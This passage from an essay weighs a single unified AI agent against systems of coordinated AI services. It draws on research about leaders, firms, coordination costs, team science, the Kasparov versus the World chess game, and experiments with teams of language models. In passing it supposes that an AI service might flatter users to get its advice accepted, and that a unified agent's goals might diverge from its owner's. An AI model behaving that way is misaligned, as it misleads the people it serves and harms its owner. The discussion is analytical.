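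Bertrand and Schoar say that they aren't estimating what managers cause. Firms don't hire executives at random, and a board that has already decided to buy competitors may look for someone who has done so before. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, later followed managers between firms in the same way and found that they also help explain a firm's exposure to market-wide risks. This link may also reflect whom firms choose to hire rather than what managers cause.

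Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) tested whether chief executives themselves change firms' policies by looking at those who left for reasons outside the board's control, such as death or illness. Policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but unusually sharply after others. This suggests that boards often decide on a change and then choose a manager who will make it. If so, some of the drive and planning that people attribute to the new chief executive came from the board, which is a committee.

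### How much of the "CEO effect" is luck?

Related research estimates what share of the differences in companies' profits is due to their chief executives. Harvard's *How much do leaders matter?* mentions a 2010 estimate of 14%. It also mentions a study in which chief executives credited themselves with 30% of their firms' performance, while directors credited them with 40%.

Markus Fitza, a management researcher, argued in 2014 that chance could produce much of the measured effect. Suppose that a firm's profits are random and independent from year to year, and that each chief executive serves for five years. Some executives will still have better averages than others. An average of five random years has one-fifth of the variance of a single year, so the executives' identities will appear to explain about 20% of the variation in profits, even though the executives had no influence on profits.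 Fitza's remedy, as Berry and Fowler describe it, is to run the same analysis on randomly generated results to see how large an "effect" chance alone produces.

In a 2017 reply, Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin used a different statistical model, which reduces the risk of crediting executives for noise, and concluded that the CEO effect was much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered that most of the effect was still due to chance.

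Berry and Fowler's criticism applies to both Fitza's remedy and Bertrand and Schoar's method. Real results aren't independent from year to year. A firm in a growing industry may have six good years in a row, and whoever is in charge then will get the credit. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors, the shuffled terms still "explained" 61% of the variation in local employment. The standard correction for fitting noise, which Bertrand and Schoar relied on, only reduced this to 52.5%. The mayors' true terms explained no more of the variation than the shuffled ones.

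Berry and Fowler applied the shuffling method to chief executives and found little evidence that they influence their firms' performance. In most of the settings Berry and Fowler studied, the test would reliably detect leaders who accounted for 15% of the variation, but it could easily miss an effect of 5%. The chief executives' own estimate of 30% therefore looks far too high, but a small effect is quite possible.

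### When the boss is in hospital

Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon studied what happened to Danish firms when their chief executives went into hospital. Each firm had the same chief executive before and after, so the comparison avoids the problem of boards choosing particular people for particular jobs. Profits fell when the chief executive was in hospital, but there was no similar fall when other senior managers were. The effect was larger in growing firms and in family-controlled firms.

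This result and Berry and Fowler's can both be true. Comparing chief executives with one another shows how much they differ, while the hospital study shows how much a firm depends on having its chief executive at work. Similarly, an airline can't fly without pilots, but passengers would struggle to tell its pilots apart by their arrival times. Boards also reject weak candidates, so the people who reach the top may be similarly good. As Berry and Fowler point out, finding no difference between leaders doesn't mean that a random person could replace them.

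The hospital study is more useful for comparing AI system designs. It suggests that someone needs to keep track of the whole business and that colleagues can't easily take over this job at short notice. In a system of services, the orchestrator would do that job. An AI orchestrator might be easier to replace than a human one, because a fresh copy could read everything the old one had recorded.

### Lone scientists and large teams

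Science offers a more direct comparison, because a scientist can publish either alone or with others. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones (who also studied national leaders) and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million patents. They found that over about five decades, teams had increasingly replaced lone authors in nearly every field. Team papers were also cited more than solo papers, and the gap had grown. Teams were producing the exceptionally influential work even in fields where lone authors once did.

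This finding counts against the idea that a brilliant individual usually does better than a group, but the study didn't compare teams and individuals with equal budgets. If a paper by five people gets twice as many citations as a paper by one, the team may still have achieved less for each hour of work. Five authors can also publicise their paper to more colleagues. The study is evidence that teams can do more when they have more people, but it is weaker evidence that they use those people efficiently.

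Citation counts also don't distinguish between kinds of influence. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to separate two kinds, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the work it was based on, because it had probably changed the direction of the field. If later authors cited it together with its sources, it had probably developed an existing idea. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it wasn't mainly caused by bold scientists preferring small teams.

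Alexander Petersen and his colleagues argue that disruption scores fall automatically as papers list more references, regardless of the ideas in them. When they reanalysed the data, they found only a very small link between disruption and team size. The original study therefore gives only weak support to the view that a few minds with a shared plan are better at finding new directions. Even if the pattern is real, it favours small teams early in a project and large ones later, so it is weak evidence for having one agent do everything.

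### The founders who failed

Stories about exceptional people are also prone to survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from successes because the failures are harder to see. Otto Lilienthal spent years building and flying gliders in Germany before he died in a crash in 1896. Percy Pilcher, a British engineer, died in a glider in 1899 before he could fly the powered aircraft he had built. Both seem to have been as determined as the Wrights, but few business books use them as examples.

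Suppose, for example, that 10,000 driven founders each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of transforming an industry, and 50 large companies each have a one-in-ten chance. On average, ten founders and five companies would succeed. Someone who read only about the successes would find twice as many founders as companies and might conclude that founders are more likely to succeed, although each company's chance was 100 times as high.

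A record that includes the failures doesn't make it easy to pick out the exceptional people either. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Of 650 leaders with at least three years in office and complete growth figures, only about 45 had a contribution distinguishable from zero. The obvious measure, average growth while the leader was in office, was so unreliable that assuming all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors. To get a sensible estimate, they had to shrink a leader's growth record towards the typical one by a factor of about six.

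The leader on the list with the largest positive contribution was Seretse Khama of Botswana, who is widely admired. The most significant negative contribution came from Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions. Several leaders with a reputation for economic success are not on the list. They may still have contributed to growth, but most terms are too short and growth is too erratic to tell. If economists with decades of data usually can't separate a leader's ability from luck, we are unlikely to be able to do it from a founder's biography.

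Survivorship bias would matter less for AI if failed attempts took few resources. A company could give a thousand copies of an agent a thousand different plans and keep the few that worked. It would need a good way to recognise a working plan and some assurance that the failures did no serious harm. Its results would also come from the large number of attempts, so no single agent would need to be exceptional.

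### Leaders who work through other people

Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who ruled Ivory Coast for 33 years, said that there was "no number two, three, or four", only himself as number one. But he needed civil servants and soldiers to carry out his decisions. Even the Wright brothers were a team of two, and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built the engine for their first aeroplane.

Sports coaches are the clearest example of people who get results entirely through others. They pick the players and decide the tactics, which the players carry out. Berry and Fowler estimate in *How Much Do Coaches Matter* that coaches account for about 20–30% of the variation in a team's success in American professional and college sports. In their wider comparison of politics, business and sport, coaches had the largest effects of any leaders.

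Leaders seem to have less influence over things their organisation doesn't control. In the same comparison, Berry and Fowler found that US state governors affected their states' levels of federal aid and property crime. They found little evidence that governors affected income or employment, which depend on millions of decisions by people who don't work for the state.

The analogy with a unified agent has a serious problem because none of the studies of political leaders, executives and coaches compares one person working alone with an organisation. They examine what happens when the person in charge is replaced or removed but the organisation stays in place. At most, they show the value of having one mind set the direction. A system of services can have this too if a capable orchestrator directs it, as when copies of one model launched the bicycle lamp. The hospital study gives some reason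 to doubt that undirected services would do as well.

A defender of the unified agent could fairly reply that all of these studies compare people with other people. All chief executives have the same number of hours in a day and have to sleep for about a third of them. An AI could be much further above the average executive than any human is, so we can't infer what it could achieve from the small differences between human executives.

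A unified agent might also not need employees. A human leader has to hire people, persuade them to follow the plan and hope they understood it, whereas a unified agent could run more copies of itself and give each one the full plan. But the copies would learn different things as they worked, so the agent would still face some of the coordination problems that limit human firms.

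## Firms and bureaucracies: what organisations gain and what coordination costs them

Human firms put up with coordination problems because large jobs take more hours and more knowledge than one person has. Even an engineer who understood every part of an airliner would not live long enough to build one alone. This explains why people work together, but not why they do so under managers when they could sell each other their work piece by piece, as AI services might do without an orchestrator.

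### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that a worker inside a firm changes departments because a manager tells him to, rather than in response to prices. Economists of the 1930s often described the economy as running itself, because prices draw people and materials to wherever they are worth most. That description doesn't explain why anyone needs managers.

Coase's explanation was that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions, within certain limits, for a wage. This is especially useful when the buyer doesn't yet know what she will need. In January the bicycle-lamp company can't list the problems it will have in March, so it hires someone to deal with whatever comes up.

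Managing people also has costs, which is why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Suppose finding and hiring a freelance translator costs the lamp company €40 of staff time per document. Handling the first document in-house costs €10 of management time, and each further one costs €1 more than the last because the manager has more to keep track of. The company should then translate about thirty documents itself and hire freelancers for the rest. Coase expected management costs to rise faster when a firm's activities are far apart or very different, and when prices change often.

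A firm can therefore waste a lot of effort and still be the cheapest way to do a job, because buying the same work on the market would waste more. Coase's reasoning also implies that a unified AI agent should do for itself whatever costs less to do than to delegate, and buy the rest from services. On this view, the likely result is a mixture of agents and services, and how much an agent delegates will change as the two costs change.

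### What specialists gain

Coase was concerned with who coordinates work, while *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) asks how finely people divide it. The paper argues that the cost of coordinating specialists limits this division more often than the size of the market does. Adam Smith had thought market size was the main limit, since a village can't keep a heart surgeon busy.

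In their model, workers start out identical and become different by specialising. A surgeon who operates every day is better at it than a doctor who operates now and then, partly because she gets more practice and partly because she has more reason to study surgery. Each member of a larger team covers fewer tasks, so output per person rises with team size. But coordination costs per person rise too. Members of a large team misunderstand each other more often and have more reason to slack off, because each gets a smaller share of what the team produces.

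As an invented example, suppose that each member of a team of n people produces 10√n, minus c(n − 1) lost to coordination. If c is 1, a person working alone produces 10. Output per person is highest in a team of 25, where each member produces 50 − 24 = 26. In a team of 100, each member produces only 100 − 99 = 1. Halving c to 0.5 quadruples the best team size to 100, and each member then produces about 50.

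More knowledge has a similar effect because it increases what a specialist can learn. Becker and Murphy use this to explain the rise in specialist doctors, from probably no more than 15% of doctors in the nineteenth century to over 75% of American doctors in recent decades. Most paediatricians still treat every childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so if paediatricians specialised further, a family might have to visit several of them. Treating cancer or liver disease takes so much knowledge that having specialists is worth the extra visits.

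The model implies that if dividing the work doesn't make each member better at their part, the best team has one member. This is a problem for teams made of copies of one foundation model. People gain from specialising because they have limited time to learn, but every copy already has the same skills. Copies can still specialise in what they hold in context, as the copy acting as a German lawyer did with the traffic rules. The model also leaves out the value of finishing sooner, because it measures only output per member. A company in a hurry might run nine copies even if each achieves less than a single copy would alone.

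### Slow communication

Bureaucratic waste has several causes, and they would affect a system of AI services in different ways. The best known among programmers is the time people spend keeping each other informed. Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from people who are already behind, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

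A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 5 people form 10 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. If each pair needed to talk for fifteen minutes a week, each person in the group of 5 would spend an hour a week talking. In the group of 50, each would spend more than twelve hours, nearly a third of a forty-hour week. In a group of 200, each would need almost fifty hours, which is more than the whole working week.

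Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If one of the 50 people coordinates the rest, there are only 49 channels, and each of the others spends fifteen minutes a week on theirs. But the coordinator spends twelve hours, and a message between two colleagues now takes two steps. If she doesn't realise that the advertising team needs to know about the German traffic rules, the team won't hear about them.

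Software can send a message almost instantly, so a system of services should do much better than a human bureaucracy if slow communication were the main cause of waste. But the receiving service still has to process the message, which uses tokens and takes up context. The coordination overhead should therefore depend on how many services need to know about each other's work. A thousand services processing separate tax returns would need almost no coordination, while ten services writing one essay could use most of their tokens on messages. Experiments with agent teams can measure this overhead directly.

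### Limited attention

Even when messages arrive instantly, someone has to spend time reading them. In a 2000 paper on hierarchies, the economist Luis Garicano explained how organisations save the time of the people who know most. Ordinary workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to someone with rarer knowledge.

For example, suppose each junior lawyer in an office handles one case a day and can deal with 80% of cases alone. A senior lawyer needs a tenth of a day to hear about a hard case and answer the question. Each junior then uses 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the senior's day, so one senior can support 50 juniors. Only the senior needs the rare knowledge, whereas without a senior the office would have to train all 50 juniors in it. If the juniors learned enough to handle 90% of cases, the senior could support 100, but the office would have to pay for the extra training.

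Garicano and Hubbard's *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* estimates from the earnings and organisation of American lawyers that working in hierarchies raises the industry's output by at least 30%. The estimate comes from fitting an economic model, which is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests the gain is substantial.

By the same arithmetic, delays build up if the office hires ten more juniors without another senior. Answering all the juniors' questions then takes 1.2 days of the senior's time each day, so after ten working days she is two days behind. The juniors have to wait even if everyone in the office works hard and sends messages promptly.

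Drexler's design for finding services uses the same idea, sending a request to a slower and more expensive service only when the nearby ones can't handle it. If limited attention is the main cause of waste, adding services should help until the orchestrator can no longer keep up. After that, improving the orchestrator should help more than adding services. The arrangement also requires the junior to recognise a hard case. If a cheap model confidently gives a wrong answer instead of passing the question up, the expensive model can't correct it.

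### Conflicting interests

Some waste comes from people who understand what their employer wants but would rather do something else. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. It arises when a principal delegates decisions to an agent (in this sense, usually a person) who may have different interests or know things the principal doesn't. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided the cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains after both.

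Suppose the lamp company's purchasing manager favours suppliers who take him to lunch, which would cost the company €50,000 a year if nobody checked. The owner spends €10,000 on audits, the manager spends €2,000 on documenting his decisions, and his choices still waste €15,000. The total cost is €27,000. It may make sense to stop there because more audits could cost more than they save, so a well-run firm may still contain waste that everyone knows about.

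Jensen and Meckling note that such costs arise in any joint effort, including writing their own paper. They also warn against treating a firm as a person with intentions, because its behaviour results from agreements among many people with conflicting aims. This is a good reason to be careful about using a corporation as an example of a unified agent. A company's failure to pursue its official goal is some evidence about its staff and owners, but much weaker evidence about what a single system with that goal would do.

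A translation service with no stake in the result wouldn't favour a supplier in return for gifts, so it would need checks for mistakes but not for dishonesty. But the firms that sell services have interests of their own. A seller who charges by the token earns more from long answers, and an adviser trained to get its advice accepted may flatter the user. If conflicting interests are the main problem, services from competing sellers should need more supervision than services with one owner. A unified agent would avoid conflicts among separate suppliers, but its owner would delegate more decisions to it, so any difference between its goals and hers could do her more harm.

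### Rules written to prevent abuse

Jensen and Meckling count operating rules and spending limits as forms of monitoring. A rule that two managers must sign every large purchase slows honest staff but limits the damage that dishonest or careless staff can do. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, showed how such arrangements change the mistakes an organisation makes, even if its members' judgement is unchanged.

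Suppose two reviewers assess 100 proposed projects, 50 good and 50 bad. Each approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so a good project passes with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

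| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Both must approve | 32 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Either may approve | 48 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

Compared with requiring both reviewers to approve a project, letting either one approve it adds 16 good projects and 16 bad ones, so it is the better rule whenever a good project gains more than a bad one loses. A venture capital fund might choose it, since the fund can lose only what it invests but may get back many times as much. Requiring both approvals makes more sense for a nuclear power station.

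Organisations can easily end up requiring too many approvals. When a bad project goes ahead and causes a scandal, someone adds another reviewer, but few people hear about a good project that never started. If five reviewers must all agree, almost no bad projects get through, but only about 16 of the 50 good ones do. A later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), also analysed committees and weighed the benefit of more thorough evaluation against its cost.

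A system of services could drop some rules if its parts didn't steal or do favours for friends, but it would still need protection against mistakes. A second check may add little protection if both reviewers are copies of the same model reading the same documents, because they may approve the same bad projects. If they always agree, both rules give the same result as one reviewer, and the second review only adds work. So if this kind of rule is a major source of waste, services should save the most where the rules exist to stop cheating, and much less where they exist to catch errors.

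### When more procedure helps

Organisations can gain from adding procedures, although complaints about bureaucracy can give the opposite impression. *Does Management Matter?*, published by Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues in 2013, reports a field experiment in which adding procedures made factories more productive.

The researchers worked with large, family-owned textile firms near Mumbai. A consulting firm spent a month assessing 20 of the textile firms' plants. At 14 of these, which belonged to firms picked at random, the consultants stayed another four months and helped managers introduce practices from a list of 38, such as recording quality defects, servicing machines on a schedule and keeping track of yarn stocks. The other six plants received only the assessment.

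The plants that got the extra help increased their use of the practices by about 38 percentage points, while the other six increased theirs by about 12. The extra help raised productivity by 17% in the first year, as quality improved and the plants kept less stock. Within three years their owners had opened more plants. They seem not to have adopted the practices earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would pay.

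The experiment covered only twenty plants in one industry, and many were badly organised to begin with, so a well-run factory would probably gain less. But it is unusually useful here because it changed the organisation and left most of the people in place, the reverse of the studies of leaders who died or changed firms. Years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, partly because managers had left, but they were still ahead of the other plants.

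If the same staff can produce 17% more when they keep better records, the same language models may also do much better or worse depending on how they are organised. So when an agent team loses to a single agent in an experiment, the team might just be badly run.

### Knowledge that stays on the spot

Better records can't capture everything a firm needs to know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Central planners rely on statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Circumstances also keep changing. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot have to make these decisions.

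Those people also need to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought that prices provide most of this information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less without needing to know why. He thought that even a single mind that knew everything about a small economy would have to attach a number like a price to each resource, because it couldn't rethink the whole plan after every small change. A unified agent with millions of decisions to make might therefore end up running a kind of market inside itself.

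Hayek's argument works best when people need to know only how scarce a resource is. It works less well for design. The advertising service could not have learned from any price that German traffic rules forbid the lamp's flashing mode. Someone had to tell the service about the rule, or direct the work on both the advert and the lamp.

### Could AI make central control work?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a US National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation because it turns local knowledge into data that a firm can copy and send to headquarters, and lets headquarters process far more of it.

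Their early examples come from ordinary software. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model who should own the assets of a chain, such as a group of cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she would keep some of the benefit if she fell out with headquarters. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés' decisions. Let λ be the factor by which this coordination multiplies the value of extra effort. Let α be the value of a manager's extra effort when she runs her café alone, as a share of its value when she works with headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership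 is sure to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this means coordination must make extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better.

That result assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If it can't, the model favours local ownership, as Hayek would expect. Headquarters must also be able to handle the information. If it can keep track of only K of N similar cafés, the condition becomes

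λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α again at 0.2, central ownership is guaranteed to be better if headquarters can follow five of the cafés and λ is above about 2.5. If AI lets headquarters follow all ten, the guarantee holds once λ is above about 1.24. Central ownership can also be better when λ is below these thresholds.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this. For example, the share of US retail sales and employment in businesses with a single shop fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. But that was long before current AI, and cheaper imports or better roads could also have helped retail chains. They accept that local control will keep some advantages where situations are rare or messages take too long, as they do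 between Earth and a Mars rover.

The model also assumes that managers can cooperate only through headquarters. This simplifies the analysis but excludes the direct dealing among services that supporters of a decentralised system have in mind. Its conclusion is about who should own and control the assets. A company could run every café from headquarters using a thousand narrow AI services, so the argument favours central direction more than it favours a unified agent.

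### Could AI make firms smaller?

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI to move work in the opposite direction, from large firms to small specialised suppliers, in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Their argument is based on the cost of connecting software. If 50 programs all connect directly to one another, developers have to maintain 1,225 connections. If the programs all follow one protocol, a shared standard for requesting and delivering work, each needs only one connection, for a total of 50. The user deals with a single interface, and a thin layer behind it sends the work to competing suppliers.

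Companies have tried to build business software from separate services before, but coordinating the services often used up much of the benefit. Two programs could both have a field called "delivery date" but define it differently. Klein and Wieczorek think language models will do better because they can work out what each program's fields mean and translate between programs. Both founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

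Klein and Wieczorek are clear that their forecast depends on the cost of checking the results. A protocol can connect any number of suppliers, but somebody still has to make sure that their work is correct and fits together. The forecast requires the cost of checking a task to grow more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. If it grows with the square root of that number, going from 4 suppliers to 16 only doubles the cost. But if someone has to check every pair of suppliers for conflicts, the number of checks goes from 6 to 120. Checking a batch of separate translations is probably close to the first case. The lamp launch is closer to the second, because a change to the lamp can affect the price, the product page and the advert.

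Klein and Wieczorek make two testable predictions. In a mature system, adding another supplier should cost about the same no matter how many it already has, and coordination costs per task should stay steady as the system grows.

Coase saw in 1937 why cheaper coordination could lead to either forecast. The telephone made it easier to manage a distant branch, which would make firms larger, but also to deal with outside suppliers, which would make them smaller. Whether firms grew or shrank depended on which cost fell more. AI reduces both costs too, as Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge, so neither forecast follows from cheaper coordination alone.

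How hard it is to check work seems more useful to examine, because it also affects how capable the central orchestrator has to be. If standard tests catch most mistakes, a simple orchestrator can delegate work to thousands of services and reject what fails. But if finding mistakes requires understanding how all the parts affect one another, the orchestrator needs the broad knowledge that Ngo expected of an overseer, and the system again has something close to a unified agent at its centre.

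## Groups of people against one person, and the same tests given to AI

Researchers can compare a group with one very good person more directly in chess, programming puzzles and psychology experiments than in studies of leaders and firms. They have now given some of the psychology experiments to language models.

### Kasparov versus the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, began a game on the internet against anyone who wanted to play. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World Team, which chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

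Microsoft, which hosted the game, worried that the crowd would lose quickly, as an earlier internet team had against Anatoly Karpov in 1996. It therefore appointed four coaches, aged 14 to 19, who each recommended a reply to Kasparov's latest move. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95% of voters saw only these recommendations. The others gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts.

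Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, was the link between the message board and the voters. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, Krush and Regan (1999) describe where the team's ideas came from. Krush found the tenth move, which nobody had played in a recorded game, while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set. She checked it with her trainers, posted it on the message board and told another coach that she would recommend it. It won 53% of the vote, and Kasparov called it a great move. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the 15th move, and the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman proposed the 18th. Someone who posted as "Yasha" proposed the 26th.

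Krush collected everyone's suggestions and refutations in a single tree of analysis. This saved people from repeating each other's work and gave voters a detailed argument for each recommendation. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three coaches agreed on something else. On move 26 her choice won by 42.61% to 42.14%.

So the World Team worked more like a small research group with a good orchestrator than like a crowd. The vote still helped filter out bad moves. On move 46, 9% of voters chose moves that would have lost, and on move 47, 15% did. If a voter picked at random had decided each of those moves, the team would have had about a 23% chance of playing a losing one.

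The game was very close, and after move 50 the position was a draw with correct play. Many members of the team blamed the defeat on bad organisation. On move 51 the board's choice lost the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, so one member showed that he could supply 5% of the votes for a move by himself. On move 58 delayed emails held up Krush's recommendation, and a weaker move won the vote.

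Computers have since worked out the result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, and these results show that the team lost the game with its 54th move. It could still have drawn after its disputed 51st move, and by move 58 it was losing whatever it played. Krush had recommended the 54th move with support from the board, while the other three coaches had all recommended moves that would have held the draw. The voters had good reason to trust her after forty moves, but relying on one person's analysis meant that they adopted her mistake too.

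A single game can't show whether one mind is better than many, especially when a different choice on one move would have changed the result. This game wasn't a clean comparison either. Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players and used a chess program, and he later admitted reading the World Team's bulletin board during the game. The team also had computers, and it put in far more hours of human effort. It had help from people close to Kasparov's level, including Khalifman, who won a world championship while the game was in progress. Nobody knows how Khalifman would have done alone, so we can't tell how much the rest of the team added.

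### Ten minutes at a time

The World Team's analysts could follow the game for months. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to make AI systems do what people intend, wanted to know what happens when nobody works on a problem for long. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from late 2018 in which programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it to someone new.

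The experiment was part of Ought's research on whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into parts that someone can do without knowing the whole task. If most mental work can be split this way, Ngo's objection that some tasks don't split cleanly matters much less.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. A simple one asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received only the problem, while later players also received a shared document of notes and the code so far. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could check.

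The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, in 288 turns of ten minutes, which is an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so this looks like a poor result, although the turns were very unevenly spread. Fifteen of the problems never had more than five players, while one had 41.

Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and they conclude only that it was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. Goldhaber later added that the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software might explain the low success rate.

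The experiment is more useful for showing where context got lost. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. In the relay with 41 players, the code had a mistake in a single line that the last player still hadn't found. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

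Players made the most progress when someone had left them a small, self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also began to label their notes so that others could skip the dead ends, and some spent whole turns tidying up. This was coordination work, though people who work alone have to do some of it too. The same player compared the relay to returning to your own project after a break without the right notes.

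This is relevant to the idea that a fresh copy of an AI orchestrator could easily replace the old one by reading its records. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so it wouldn't run out of time the way the players did. But it would still have to learn from the notes what mattered, and it could still inherit a mistake that nobody had noticed.

The relay is a weaker test of task decomposition, because the players worked on the whole problem one after another. In later experiments, Ought gave people separate pieces of an argument to evaluate. Their judgements helped distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the method was unreliable even for arguments with five steps or fewer.

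### When a group matches its best member

Psychologists often compare a group with its members. A group achieves weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does at least as well as its best member would alone. Weak synergy alone isn't much use to someone who could have asked the best member instead.

Groups of people are most likely to achieve strong synergy when the answer is demonstrable, meaning that a member who has found it can show the others that it is right. In 2002, Laughlin, Bonner and Miner tested groups on a code-breaking puzzle in which ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9. Solvers write sums in letters and receive the answers in letters. If A + B = A, then B must be zero, and everyone in the group can see why. The groups did better than the best individuals.

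An answer that rests on experience is harder to demonstrate, so the group has to work out whom to trust. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on people, which found that groups usually achieve only weak synergy when they don't know who their expert is. When they do know, as in a 2002 study by Bonner and colleagues, members defer to the expert and the group does about as well as the expert would alone.

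In some tasks, no member of a group has enough information to find the answer alone. Suppose three managers are choosing between two suppliers. All of them know the same three strengths of supplier A. Supplier B has six strengths, but each manager knows a different two. Each manager therefore prefers A, by three strengths to two, although B has twice as many. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Talking helps only if the managers mention what the others don't know, but people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. One person who knew all nine strengths would find the choice easy.

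### The same tasks with language models

Pappu and colleagues gave three of the classic tasks to teams of language models. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness for survival after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. NASA and the US Coast Guard supplied the official rankings. The third is a hidden profile, in which the team ranks four candidates for student president and the information all members have points to the wrong candidate.

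The main experiments used four agents. Each first answered alone, and then they discussed the task for four rounds, speaking in random order. Every agent had the whole conversation in its context. Each then gave a final answer, and the majority decided. There was no orchestrator, and no agent had a special role.

In the simplest version, one agent received all the expert information. The researchers either told the team who the expert was or left the team to work this out. They measured errors by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position, so an item ranked third that should be first adds two. Random rankings would have an average error of about 75 on the survival tasks and 5 on the election.

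| Task | One expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The teams did much worse than their expert but at least as well as their average member. In the election task, teams that didn't know who the expert was performed worse than random guessing, because most members had only the misleading information.

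Pappu and colleagues divide the loss into a failure to identify the expert and a failure to use what the expert knows. They measure the first by how much the team improves when told who the expert is, and the second by the loss that remains. In the yacht task, naming the expert reduced the error by only 1.2, which left the team 9.2 behind the expert. It made no real difference in the Moon task, but removed more than two-fifths of the loss in the election task.

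The team of four experts used the same discussion format and did about as well as one expert alone, which suggests that the loss didn't come from the confusion of four agents talking at once. However, the researchers ran this check only a few times. The loss seems to arise when one agent knows much more than the others.

The researchers had explicitly told every agent to start from the expert's complete ranking and to avoid compromise. They later used software to search for better instructions for the Moon task, and it settled on telling agents that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. This cut the teams' error from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert's error when working alone was 13.6.

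In another version of the tasks, the researchers divided the expert information among all four agents. For the election, this is the usual form of a hidden profile. Telling the team who knew about which candidate reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.8, while a single agent with all the information had an error of 2.6. The single agent did better than the team on all three tasks. This version roughly compares a unified agent, with everything in one context, to a group whose members have to tell each other what they know. It doesn't test whether a team can match its best member, because the single agent wasn't on the team.

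### How different are people?

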